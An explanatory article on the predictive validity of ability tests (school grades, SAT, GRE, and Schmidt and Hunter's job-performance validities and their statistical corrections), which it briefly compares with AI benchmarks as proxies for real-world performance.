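# Predictive validity of ability tests and AI benchmarks without a settled theory of intelligence

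## What does it mean to say that a test predicts performance?

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast an outcome measured later or elsewhere, such as exam grades, a supervisor's ratings or the amount of work a person completes. Schools, armies and employers have relied on tests of general mental ability for about a century because the scores forecast such outcomes, yet psychologists still disagree about what the tests measure. Researchers and companies now use AI benchmarks in much the same way. They take a model's score on a fixed set of tasks as a sign of how it will do on other tasks, often without an agreed account of what ability the score reflects.

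Choosing test questions for what they predict dates back to the first modern intelligence test. In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon kept a question if older children passed it more often than younger ones and if it separated children who succeeded at school from those who failed. *Intellectual Assessment*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological assessment, describes this history and adds that some of the most widely used intelligence tests are still based more on psychometrics, the statistics of mental measurement, than on a clear theory.

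### Test scores, for people and for AI models

A test score is a number that a fixed rule assigns to a performance, such as the count of correct answers on a written driving test. General mental ability (GMA) is what performance on varied cognitive tests has in common, and researchers usually estimate it with a total score. In their review of hiring methods, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) treat "intelligence" and "general cognitive ability" as other names for GMA. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Cognitive Ability Construct Definitions*, describe GMA as the ability to learn and solve problems.

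In practice, the total depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. The General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of 12 tests from the US Department of Labor, yields a GMA score from three of them: vocabulary, arithmetic reasoning and three-dimensional space. The psychologist John Hunter used a different total from the same battery, adding a computation test and counting vocabulary and arithmetic reasoning twice. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) treats both totals as measures of GMA. Whether such totals reflect one real cause, the general factor or *g*, is a separate dispute.

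An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides the classic kind into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with separate training and evaluation portions, a metric and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, for example, a model must name the digit in a small image of handwriting, and its score is the share of evaluation images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the models to test takers and the images to test questions. They say that accuracy on the evaluation images is a good estimate of accuracy on further images from the same source if the evaluation images are a large random sample that was not used in training. A conclusion about any other task needs extra assumptions, and evidence for them.

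People routinely draw such conclusions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says benchmarks are valuable as proxies for real-world performance. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) applies psychologists' standard to them, asking whether differences between models' scores go with differences in outcomes outside the benchmark, and whether a benchmark adds information beyond general indicators of capability. Psychologists call that added information incremental validity. A driving theory test would have it if the scores improved a forecast that already used the instructor's opinion. The concepts behind benchmarks are often unsettled too. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either had a contested definition of what they measured or did not define it.

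### From scores to a validity coefficient

The criterion is the outcome that the test's users want to forecast. For a driving theory test, it might be the number of accidents a driver has over the next five years. No criterion is a perfect record of performance, and *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991), a study of how the US armed services could measure job performance, treats the quality of the criterion as a question that comes before the strength of any statistical relationship. Accident counts leave out near misses, so they omit an important part of good driving, which is called criterion deficiency. They also include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault, which is called criterion contamination. Contamination does the most damage when the irrelevant factor also affects the test. For instance, grades in military training come largely from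 written tests, so they may depend more on verbal ability than the job does. A written aptitude test may then seem to predict soldiering better than it does.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, cite correlations of .44 between height and weight among US adults and only .11 between taking an antihistamine and relief from sneezing and a runny nose. A validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and a criterion. If a driving school correlated its pupils' theory scores with their later safety records, the result would be the theory test's validity coefficient for safe driving. The same test would have another coefficient for parking, perhaps a very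 different one.

Researchers collect test scores and performance measures in one of two ways. In a predictive study, a restaurant tests every applicant, files the scores and compares them with the cooks' performance a year later. In a concurrent study, the restaurant tests the cooks it already employs and compares their scores with their current ratings. A concurrent study is quicker, but it leaves out the applicants the restaurant turned away and the cooks who no longer work there.

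### Observed and operational validity

The observed validity is the correlation calculated directly from the data. It can understate how well a test would predict performance among real applicants, for two main reasons.

One reason a test may predict performance poorly is that the criterion is unreliable. Criterion reliability is the consistency of the outcome measure, for example how closely two teachers agree when they mark the same essay. If the marks depend heavily on which teacher gave them, even the best test of writing ability cannot predict them closely.

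Range restriction occurs when the people studied have a narrower spread of scores than the group the test will be used on, and it can lower a correlation considerably. Height is a large advantage in basketball, but it does much less to separate better professionals from worse ones because nearly all of them are tall. Suppose test and criterion correlate at .50 among all applicants and the employer hires the top-scoring half. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation among the people hired is only about .33. Salgado and Moscoso call this restriction direct, since the employer selected on the test itself. It is indirect if the employer selected on something else correlated with the test score, such as school grades.

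Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, define operational validity as the validity to expect after correcting for criterion unreliability and, "where appropriate", for range restriction. Researchers don't correct for measurement error in the test itself, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

One study can yield two quite different figures, an observed validity and an operational one, and the operational one depends on what the researcher puts into the correction formulas. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (Oh and Le, 2024) gives the example of an observed validity of .30, which is corrected to .60 if the reliability of the performance ratings is .25, and to .52 if it is one third. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 tables gave only corrected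 values, which they also called "true validities". Sackett and colleagues print observed and corrected values side by side, so a reader can see how much the correction adds.

Single studies are also noisy. Schmidt and Hunter report that a typical validity study had only 40 to 70 employees, and that until the late 1970s psychologists took the scatter between such studies for real differences between workplaces. Chance alone produces a lot of scatter in samples that small. If the correlation in the whole population were .30, about 95 in 100 studies of 55 people would find a correlation between .04 and .52. Meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies, removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove errors that all the studies share or errors from applying the same wrong correction to all of them.

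### What a correlation means for one person

The National Research Council illustrates individual prediction with an invented group of 400 people, whose test scores and job performance correlate at .40:

| Job performance | Low test score | Middle test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| Above average | 11 | 24 | 30 |
| Adequate | 40 | 144 | 53 |
| Unacceptable | 47 | 16 | 2 |
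| Total | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Nearly half of the low scorers do unacceptable work, compared with 2 in 100 high scorers. But an employer who rejected every low scorer would also reject 53 people whose work would have been adequate or better.

For a test with many possible scores, a formula can replace the table. Assume that test scores and performance are bivariate normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that they relate to each other along a straight line with even scatter around it. Express both in standard deviations from the average; the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and someone one standard deviation above average is ahead of about 84% of people. Among people with test score *x*, performance then averages *r* × *x*, and its own standard deviation is √(1 − *r*²). For someone at *x* = 1, expected performance is therefore *r*, and the chance of performing above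 the general average is

Φ(*r* / √(1 − *r*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z*. With *r* = .51, the fraction is .51 / .86 = .59, and Φ(.59) is about .72.

Three correlations recur in the argument over hiring tests, .51, .31 and .22, and they give these chances:

| Correlation | Chance of above-average performance, one standard deviation above the mean on the test | The same, two standard deviations above | Correlation squared |
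|---|---|---|---|
| .51 | 72% | 88% | 26% |
| .31 | 63% | 74% | 10% |
| .22 | 59% | 67% | 5% |
| 0 (no information) | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Even with a correlation of .51, 28 in 100 people with this good score perform below average. With a correlation of .22, 41 in 100 do, compared with 50 by chance. These figures are idealised, since real performance ratings seldom follow a neat bell curve. They also assume the correlation holds for the group the person comes from, so for a job applicant the relevant correlation is a sound estimate of operational validity.

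### Correlation and "variance explained"

The last column of the table gives *r*², which researchers often quote instead of the correlation. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and *r*² is the share of the variance in the criterion that a straight-line forecast from the test accounts for. A correlation of .31 therefore "explains" only about 10% of the variance in performance, which can make the test seem not worth using.

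Funder and Ozer think squaring correlations is misleading, and they illustrate this with a borrowed example. A player tosses a nickel (5 cents) and a dime (10 cents) and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates with the total payoff at .45 and the dime's at .89. Squaring these correlations gives 20% and 80%, which suggests that dimes matter four times as much as nickels, although a dime is worth only twice as much. Oh and Le make the same complaint about hiring tests, where squaring makes a validity of .40 look four times as large as one of .20 instead of twice as large.

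In the table, the advantage over a coin toss shrinks nearly in proportion to the correlation. When *r* falls from .51 to .22, the advantage falls from 22 percentage points to 9, about two fifths of its original size. Variance explained falls much further, from 26% to 5%.

Squaring the correlation is still useful for working out how much uncertainty remains about one person's performance after the test. At *r* = .51, 74% of the variance in performance remains, so the standard deviation of performance among people with the same test score is about 86% of the standard deviation among people in general. At *r* = .22, it is about 98%. None of the three correlations is high enough to give a close forecast for a single applicant.

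When an employer hires hundreds of people, individual prediction errors largely cancel out, and the average gain in performance is proportional to *r*. If the employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, their test scores average about .80 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected performance is then .80 × *r* standard deviations above what random hiring would bring, which is .41 at *r* = .51, .25 at .31 and .18 at .22. For this reason Schmidt and Hunter treat the practical value of a hiring method as directly proportional to its validity.

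Small effects can also add up over repeated occasions. Funder and Ozer cite the psychologist Robert Abelson's calculation that batting skill in baseball correlates at only .056 with the result of a single turn at bat, which is about a third of one percent of the variance. But a regular player bats some 550 times a season, and over that many turns the difference between a weak hitter and a strong one is worth millions of dollars in salary. Funder and Ozer add that some effects level off or reverse with repetition, so there should be a reason to expect a small effect to accumulate before anyone relies on it.

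## How well do ability tests predict results at school and university?

Intelligence tests were first designed to predict school performance, and they still predict it better than they predict other outcomes. But the correlation varies considerably with the outcome researchers choose and how highly selected the students are.

### School grades

Roth and colleagues (2015) pooled 240 samples, with 105,185 pupils in total, to estimate the correlation between intelligence test scores and school grades. The average observed correlation was .44, or .54 after they corrected for measurement error and range restriction. The .54 is not quite an operational validity, because they also corrected for error in the intelligence tests themselves.

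| Grades | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All grades | .44 | .54 |
| Mathematics and science | .42 | .49 |
| Languages | .36 | .44 |
| Primary school | .40 | .45 |
| Middle and high school | .46 | .54 to .58 |

Roth and colleagues found that the correlation rose as pupils grew older. Earlier researchers had expected it to fall, since weaker pupils leave and the spread of scores narrows. One explanation for the rise is that pupils can make up for a low score with practice in primary school, but later material is too hard for that.

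Grades also depend on things that an ability test does not measure. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) combined 74 studies that measured both intelligence and motivation, with 80,145 people in total. Together, the two accounted for 24% of the variance in achievement. About 16 of those 24 percentage points were unique to intelligence, about 4 were unique to motivation, and the remaining 4 were shared.

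Duckworth, Quinn and Tsukayama (2012) followed two groups of middle school students and found that intelligence predicted standardized achievement test scores better than self-control did, while self-control was the better predictor of report card grades. They argue that intelligence helps students solve problems they haven't been taught to solve, while self-control helps them study, hand in homework and behave well in class, all of which teachers reward.

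### National exams

The highest well-known figure comes from England. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) compared more than 70,000 children's scores on a set of reasoning tests at age 11 with their results in the GCSEs, the national exams that English pupils sit at 16. The correlation was .81.

The .81 figure is a correlation between two latent variables, which researchers infer from what several measures have in common. Thompson (2013), in *IQ and GCSE results in England r=0.81*, explains that Deary and colleagues extracted one factor from the reasoning tests and another from the most commonly taken GCSEs, and correlated the two. Each factor leaves out whatever is peculiar to a single test or exam, such as a lucky guess, a harsh examiner or a gift for one subject. Raw totals still contain some of that, so they correlate less strongly. If pupils'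 test totals correlated at .95 with the ability factor and their exam totals at .90 with the exam factor, the two totals would correlate at only .95 × .81 × .90, or about .69. The raw figure is the relevant one for a school that uses the test.

General ability at 11 correlated less strongly with grades in single subjects than with the exam factor. The correlations were about .77 for mathematics, .69 for English and .43 for art and design (58.6%, 48% and 18.1% of the variance in grades).

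Deary and colleagues also reported how many pupils gained five or more GCSEs at grades A* to C, a threshold that mattered to pupils at the time. Of the children with average ability at 11, 58% reached it, compared with 91% of those one standard deviation above average and 16% of those one standard deviation below. Ability did not explain all the differences in results. Girls had no advantage in general ability, but they did better than boys in every subject except physics, and 61% of them reached the threshold, compared with 50% of boys.

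### The SAT and ACT in university admission

American colleges have traditionally considered an applicant's high school grade point average (GPA), which runs from 0 to 4.0, and their score on the SAT or the ACT, two national admission tests. Colleges already have the grades, so they need to know the test's incremental validity, which is how much it improves predictions made from grades alone.

*Results and Key Takeaways from the National SAT Validity Study*, published by the College Board, which owns the SAT, covers more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges. SAT scores predicted college performance about as well as school grades did, and the two together predicted it better than either alone. A later College Board study of students who started in 2018 found that the scores continued to predict cumulative grades into the fourth year. That study left out students who had dropped out by then,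 so it covers only those who had done reasonably well at college.

At the most selective colleges, test scores seem to predict first-year grades much better than school GPA does. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, analysed the records of 14,620 students who entered between 2017 and 2023. Ivy-Plus means the eight Ivy League colleges plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. School GPA accounted for 4.7% of the variance in first-year college grades and test scores for 18.6%, roughly equivalent to correlations of .22 and .43. Using both raised the figure only to 18.9%. With students' backgrounds held constant, those with an SAT score of 1600 earned first-year GPAs 0.43 points higher than those with 1200. The equivalent gap in school GPA, between 4.0 and 3.2, was associated with a difference of less than 0.1 points.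 Students who had applied without sending a score did about as well as those who had scored 1300.

Studies of less select students have found different results. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark followed pupils from Chicago's public schools and found that high school GPA predicted college graduation much better than ACT scores did. Allensworth told the Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that her study covered a general population of high school students, before colleges had selected among them.

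Friedman and colleagues accept that tests seem to predict results better in more selective settings, and they offer some reasons. Grade inflation pushes many of the strongest pupils to the 4.0 ceiling, so school grades no longer distinguish between them. School grades also partly reflect attendance, which may matter more for finishing a degree in Chicago than for first-year marks at Yale. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so neither refutes the other. The Ivy-Plus result is the relevant one for a college whose applicants nearly all have top grades.

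Most colleges stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic, but by March 2025 eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges had announced that they would require them again. Friedman and colleagues list Brown, Dartmouth, Harvard, Stanford and Yale among the institutions that cited their research when changing policy.

The University of California's governing board removed the SAT from admissions in 2020, as LAist's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026) recounts, although the university's own analysis that year had found that test scores and school grades each improved forecasts of first-year grades. According to Zinshteyn's *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (2026), professors there now say that students arrive unprepared, and many want the test back. The university plans to complete a new review of the SAT by June 2027.

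The regents have heard mixed evidence on the effects of dropping the test. In September 2026, administrators told them that retention and graduation rates at the Los Angeles campus had risen since the change (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents discuss standardized testing amid calls to reinstate requirements*, 2026). Two months later, two researchers told them that the Los Angeles and Berkeley campuses had admitted a more diverse group of students but that readiness had declined (Daily Bruin, *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity*, 2026). Both findings compare years before and after 2020, and the pandemic disrupted the same students' schooling, so they can't isolate the effect of dropping the test. They also don't measure the test's predictive validity, which depends on whether higher scorers do better than lower scorers within the same class.

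### Graduate school, and what selection does to a correlation

The weakest results come from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which many American universities have used to select master's and doctoral students. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, pooled 1,744 results from 208 studies. GRE scores accounted for 2.25% of the variance across all outcomes and 4% of the variance in overall graduate GPA, which correspond to correlations of .15 and .20. GRE scores also became less predictive over time.

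Feldon and colleagues add that 61.6% of the results were not statistically significant, and they treat such results as showing no predictive value. That reading is too strong, because small studies often fail to detect real correlations. If the true correlation were .20, about seven in ten studies of 50 students would find no significant correlation.

An older meta-analysis reached a much more favourable conclusion from similar raw numbers. Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones (2001), in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations*, covered 82,659 students and reported these correlations with graduate GPA:

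| Predictor | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | .23 | .34 |
| GRE Quantitative | .21 | .32 |
| GRE Analytical | .24 | .36 |
| GRE Subject Test (knowledge of one field) | .31 | .41 |
| Undergraduate grades | .28 | .30 |

The observed correlations for the three general tests are close to the .20 that Feldon and colleagues found. The disagreement is mostly about whether the observed or the corrected correlations describe how useful the tests are. The meta-analyses do conflict on whether the correlations have changed over time, since Kuncel and colleagues found no link between a study's year and the size of its correlation.

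The argument for correction is that range restriction is severe at this level, because doctoral programmes admit few of their applicants. *How selective are psychology graduate programs?* reports an average admission rate of 11% across 253 psychology programmes.

Most programmes also weigh scores against other qualities, which can reduce the correlation further. Suppose that GRE scores and research experience are unrelated among applicants and that each correlates at .50 with later performance. If a programme admits the top 11% on the GRE alone, the GRE will correlate with performance at only about .23 among its students. If it admits the top 11% on the sum of the two, the correlation drops to about .15, because a student admitted with a low score must have a great deal of research experience, which improves their performance. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and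 correlation studies of standardized tests*, makes the general point that the size of the effect depends on how a programme weights its criteria.

This kind of selection is hard to see in the scores. In the invented programme that adds the two qualities together, the spread of GRE scores among students is still 77% of the spread among applicants, which happens to match the figure Kuncel and colleagues give for real GRE verbal scores.

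One psychology department admitted doctoral students without regard to their GRE scores. In *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range*, Huitema and Stein (1993) found that the 138 students who enrolled had practically the same spread of scores as the 204 applicants, and that total GRE score correlated with the students' performance at between .55 and .70. Kuncel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ten studies of psychology programmes in which the verbal and quantitative scores each correlated with graduate GPA at only .15. A single department with 138 students can't settle the general figure, but we would expect this difference if selecting students by their scores hides much of the GRE's validity.

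Statistical corrections try to estimate the correlation among applicants from the correlation among students. Critics such as Schönemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, argue that these corrections rest on assumptions that real data seldom meet. The corrected figure can be too high or too low. A formula that assumes selection on the GRE alone would raise the .15 in the invented programme only to about .19, far short of the true .50. The safest conclusion is that the correlation among applicants is higher than the .20 among students, but nobody knows precisely by how much.

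### Did the designers build the agreement in?

Binet and Simon kept questions that separated successful pupils from unsuccessful ones, so scores on their test were bound to match school performance to some extent. A sceptic can therefore say that the correlation between intelligence tests and grades only shows that the designers chose questions that predict school success.

If a test's designers chose its questions because the answers matched school performance, that match can't serve as independent proof that the test measures intelligence. This is a much weaker argument against using the test for prediction. Deary and colleagues compared children's scores at 11 with their GCSE results five years later, and the scores predicted the results well, however the questions were chosen.

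Overlap in content explains only part of why ability tests predict grades. The meta-analysis software psychmeta includes the samples behind Roth and colleagues' averages. In one of them, 352 Italian fourth-graders took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal test in which the child picks the piece that completes a pattern. Their scores correlated with their grades at .38, close to the .40 average for primary schools, although no school teaches pattern completion as a subject. Overlap does help in graduate school, where the GRE Subject Tests, which test knowledge of a field, predicted grades better than the general tests did.

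Ability scores also predict how fast people learn new material. Lubinski, in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* (2025), describes 12-year-olds who took the SAT. Those who scored as well as the average college-bound high school senior could cover a full high school course in three weeks, and they later earned doctorates at about ten times the usual rate. Families that enter a 12-year-old for a college entrance exam are unusual, so home environment probably contributed to the doctorates along with ability.

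### Do scores stand in for family income?

Children from richer families get higher test scores on average and do better at school, but family income doesn't seem to fully explain why the tests predict school results. If it did, income would correlate with school results at least as strongly as test scores do. Across many studies, the family's socio-economic status correlates with school performance at about .25, and children's cognitive ability at about .53. However, these measures of status are crude and miss much of what parents do for their children.

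Friedman and colleagues could check this more closely, because they had each student's family income group, race, type of high school and route of admission. Before they adjusted for these factors, an extra 100 points on the SAT went with a first-year GPA 0.17 points higher. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.11, so somewhat more than a third of the apparent effect overlapped with background and admission route. The difference was still about 0.10 when they compared students from the same high school.

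They also looked for what they call calibration bias. If rich families could buy SAT points without improving their children's preparation, a poorer student with the same score should be better prepared and get better grades at college. Instead, among students who scored 1400, those from disadvantaged high schools had a first-year GPA 0.03 points lower than other students, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and those from under-represented minorities had one 0.11 points lower. This check would miss the bias if professors or colleges put poorer students at a disadvantage, because their grades would be biased too.

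Feldon and colleagues found that the GRE's predictions were weaker in samples with more people of colour, although the trend fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .06).

A test score can predict results without being a measure of inborn talent. *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?*, a commentary on Dartmouth's return to testing, describes SAT scores as a mixture of talent, family resources, school quality and much else, and argues that colleges should treat the same score as a bigger achievement for some students than for others. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that disadvantaged applicants to Dartmouth sometimes withheld scores that would have helped them get in.

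*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with comparable SAT or ACT scores. The abstract of a newer version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who gets into the best colleges and why?* (2025), reports that SAT and ACT scores strongly predicted success after college, while the three factors behind the richest children's advantage had no correlation with it, or a negative one.

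## How did Schmidt and Hunter reach a validity of .51 for job performance?

Research on school results draws on tens of thousands of pupils, but for decades research on jobs relied on small studies whose results disagreed. A test that seemed to identify good machinists at one factory could seem useless at the next, although the job looked the same. From the 1930s psychologists attributed this to differences between jobs that were too small for job analysts to detect. Schmidt and Hunter call this belief the theory of situational specificity. If the theory was right, no single figure could describe how well ability tests predict job performance, and each employer needed its own study.

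### Why small studies disagree

In the 1970s the psychologist Frank Schmidt led research on hiring at the US Office of Personnel Management. Court cases were challenging hiring methods, and the office wanted better evidence that its tests worked. In 1977 Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of the disagreement between studies of hiring tests was sampling error, the chance variation that comes from studying a small group of people.

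Suppose a test correlates at exactly .25 with performance in every workplace, and ten employers each study 70 employees. Typical results would be .05, .13, .17, .21, .24, .26, .29, .33, .36 and .43. The employer who found .43 would probably adopt the test and the one who found .05 would probably drop it, although it works equally well for both. With 70 employees, a correlation has to reach about .24 to be statistically significant, so about 45 in 100 such studies would fall short.

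Schmidt et al. (1993) argue that believers in situational specificity did not understand this. They trusted a local study to measure a test's validity in that workplace, and they thought significance tests accounted for chance.

Real studies also disagree less as they get larger. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences checked this on 755 studies of the Department of Labor's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). The committee's results appear in *GATB Validities*, from the National Academies Press, and they show how the observed validity of general ability scores spread out in samples of different sizes:

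| Observed validity | All 755 studies | More than 100 people | More than 200 people | More than 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or below | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| .01 to .10 | 12.4% | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| .11 to .20 | 24.7% | 33.4% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| .21 to .30 | 27.4% | 33.3% | 40.8% | 51.5% |
| .31 to .40 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| Above .40 | 12.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% |

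About half of all the studies found a validity between .11 and .30. Among the 33 studies with more than 300 people, 85% did.

Schmidt and Hunter turned their argument into a method called validity generalization. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe it as a kind of meta-analysis that asks whether a test predicts job performance whatever the setting. The researcher first averages the correlations, giving larger studies more weight, and then works out how much scatter chance alone would produce. If the average correlation is *r* and the average sample has *N* people, the variance to expect from chance is about

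(1 − *r*²)² / (*N* − 1).

The researcher subtracts this from the observed variance. What remains may reflect real differences between workplaces, or differences in how reliably the studies measured performance and how narrow their ranges of scores were. If little variance remains, or if nearly all of the remaining distribution of validities lies above zero, an employer can expect the test to have some validity and doesn't need to run a new study to establish that.

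In the 515 GATB studies that Hunter analysed, the average observed validity was .25 and the average sample had about 75 people. Sampling error alone would give the validities a standard deviation of .11, and the actual standard deviation was .15. Sampling error therefore accounts for a little over half of the variance, and the rest could reflect real differences. The committee accepted that validities found for some jobs carry over to others that nobody has studied. It also calculated that about 90% of the jobs in the GATB studies had true validities between .2 and .4, so the tests were useful for almost all jobs, but more useful for some than for others.

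### The aptitude battery studies

The US Employment Service, which referred unemployed people to employers, began these studies in the 1940s to work out which of the battery's tests suited each job. According to *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), about 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who already held the job, and their supervisors rated them on a standard form. In the others, Employment Service offices tested applicants but did not pass the scores to the employer.

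Hunter analysed these studies in reports for the Department of Labor in the early 1980s, including one in 1983, and in a widely cited 1984 article with Ronda Hunter. The 515 studies included 38,620 people in total; 425 studies measured job performance and 90 measured training success. Four fifths of the studies dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Schmidt and Hunter later described the data as covering 515 different jobs, but some pairs of studies covered the same workers and differed only in the measure of performance. The committee's data tape counted each such pair once and had 491 studies from this set.

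For jobs of medium complexity, the average observed validity was .28. Hunter then made two corrections, which brought it to .51.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Supervisors don't fully agree about who is good at a job. Hunter assumed a criterion reliability of .60, which means that 60% of the variance in ratings reflects real differences in performance and 40% is error. A rating then correlates with the performance behind it at √.60, or .77. If the error is random, the test can't predict it, so the correlation between test and rating is only .77 times the correlation between test and performance. Dividing by .77 reverses this:

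corrected validity = observed validity / √(criterion reliability) = .28 / .77 = .36.

Hunter took the reliability of .60 from a general survey of research on performance measures. Most of the GATB studies that reported a reliability had asked the same supervisor to rate the same employee again, typically about two weeks later. The average reliability in these studies was .86, but a supervisor may remember the earlier rating, so comparing ratings from two different supervisors is a better check. Salgado and Moscoso later found 39 GATB studies that had used two raters, with an average reliability of .70. With that value the corrected validity would be .33, so this choice matters less than the next one. Supervisors' ratings may also be a poor record of the work itself, which is a larger problem that no correction for random error can fix.

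### Correcting for a narrow spread of scores

To correct for range restriction, Hunter needed to know how widely scores varied among the applicants for each job, which none of the studies had recorded. He assumed that applicants' scores for any job varied as much as scores across the whole US workforce, and he estimated that spread by combining the studies.

The estimate uses the rule that the variance in a mixed group equals the average variance inside its subgroups plus the variance of the subgroups' averages. Suppose a workforce is split equally between two jobs, with average scores of 85 and 115 and a standard deviation of 15 in each. The variance inside each job is 225, and the variance of the two averages is also 225, so the total is 450 and the workforce's standard deviation is 21.2. The standard deviation in each job is therefore 71% of the workforce's. In Hunter's studies of job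 performance, this ratio averaged .67.

The correction formula uses the inverse of this ratio, *U*, which is the applicants' spread divided by the employees' spread. Here *U* is 1 / .67, or 1.49. The formula assumes that the line relating scores to performance has the same slope for applicants and employees, and that performance scatters around the line equally in both groups.

Set the standard deviations of scores and performance among employees to 1, and call their correlation *r*. Performance then rises by *r* for each standard deviation on the test, and the variance around the line is 1 − *r*². Among applicants, scores spread out *U* times as far, so the part of performance that follows the line has a standard deviation of *rU*. The total variance of the applicants' performance is *r*²*U*² + 1 − *r*², which is the same as 1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1). The correlation among applicants is the first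 standard deviation divided by the second:

*rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)).

With *r* = .36 and *U* = 1.49, the top of the fraction is .54 and the bottom is 1.08, which gives .50. Sackett and colleagues report the same inputs and the same intermediate figure of .36, but a final result of .51. The difference of .01 probably comes from rounding. The correction for range restriction accounts for about two thirds of the total rise from .28 to .51.

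The .51 depends heavily on a ratio of .67 between the standard deviation of test scores among employees and that across the workforce, but accounts of Hunter's work differ on this ratio. The National Academies Press chapter gives .80, from standard deviations of 42.2 among employees and 53.0 across the workforce. Salgado and Moscoso report that Hunter's own estimate for the workforce was about 61, and dividing 42.2 by 61 gives .69. A ratio of .80 would bring the corrected validity to only .44, so the published .51 must come from a ratio close to .67. Sackett and colleagues think a ratio that low is implausible in studies where employers never saw the scores. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the comparison with the workforce because unemployed people looking for all kinds of jobs took the battery.

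### Job complexity

The figure of .51 applies to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled trades and senior clerical or junior administrative work. Schmidt and Hunter say that these make up 62% of jobs in the US economy. Hunter had sorted jobs into five levels by what the work required people to do with information and with objects. The levels ranged from jobs that involve combining information to reach new conclusions to jobs that consist of loading and unloading machines.

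| Type of job | Employees studied | Observed validity | Hunter's corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 2,424 | .30 | .58 |
| Complex technical | 1,142 | .31 | .56 |
| Medium complexity | 12,705 | .27 | .51 |
| Semi-skilled | 13,367 | .20 | .40 |
| Unskilled | 1,155 | .14 | .23 |

The employee numbers and observed validities come from the committee's reanalysis. Its figure for medium complexity is .27 instead of .28 because the Employment Service had corrected some coding errors in the data.

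General ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs, even in the observed validities before any correction. The usual explanation is that learning and problem-solving make more difference in complex work. There is less evidence for the most and least complex jobs, since 85% of the employees worked in medium-complexity or semi-skilled jobs.

The figure of .51 is therefore somewhat too high for jobs in general, even by Hunter's own method, which gave an average of .45 across all the job performance studies. The range from .23 to .58 is also hard to reconcile with Schmidt and Hunter's claim that validity varies little across different kinds of jobs. Their data support the weaker claim that the tests predict performance to some extent at every level.

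### The 1998 review

The .51 became famous through the 1998 review, which set it beside the validities of 18 other ways to choose employees. For each, Schmidt and Hunter also estimated how well it would predict performance in combination with a GMA test. These are some of their results:

| Selection method | Validity alone | Validity combined with a GMA test |
|---|---|---|
| GMA test | .51 | – |
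| Work sample (trying out part of the job) | .54 | .63 |
| Structured interview (the same questions for everyone) | .51 | .63 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .65 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .55 |
| Conscientiousness test | .31 | .60 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .54 |
| Years of education | .10 | .52 |
| Handwriting analysis | .02 | .51 |

Schmidt and Hunter concluded that a GMA test should be the main tool for hiring and that the other methods should supplement it. The test was cheap, it suited applicants with no experience, and by their figures only work samples predicted performance better.

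A supplement is most useful if it measures something the GMA test misses. Integrity tests, which employers use to screen out people likely to steal or fight at work, are uncorrelated with GMA. The combined validity of two uncorrelated predictors is the square root of the sum of their squared validities, so GMA and integrity tests together reach √(.51² + .41²) = .65. Work samples alone predict performance better than integrity tests do, but they correlate with GMA at .38, so part of what they measure is already in the GMA score and the combination reaches only .63.

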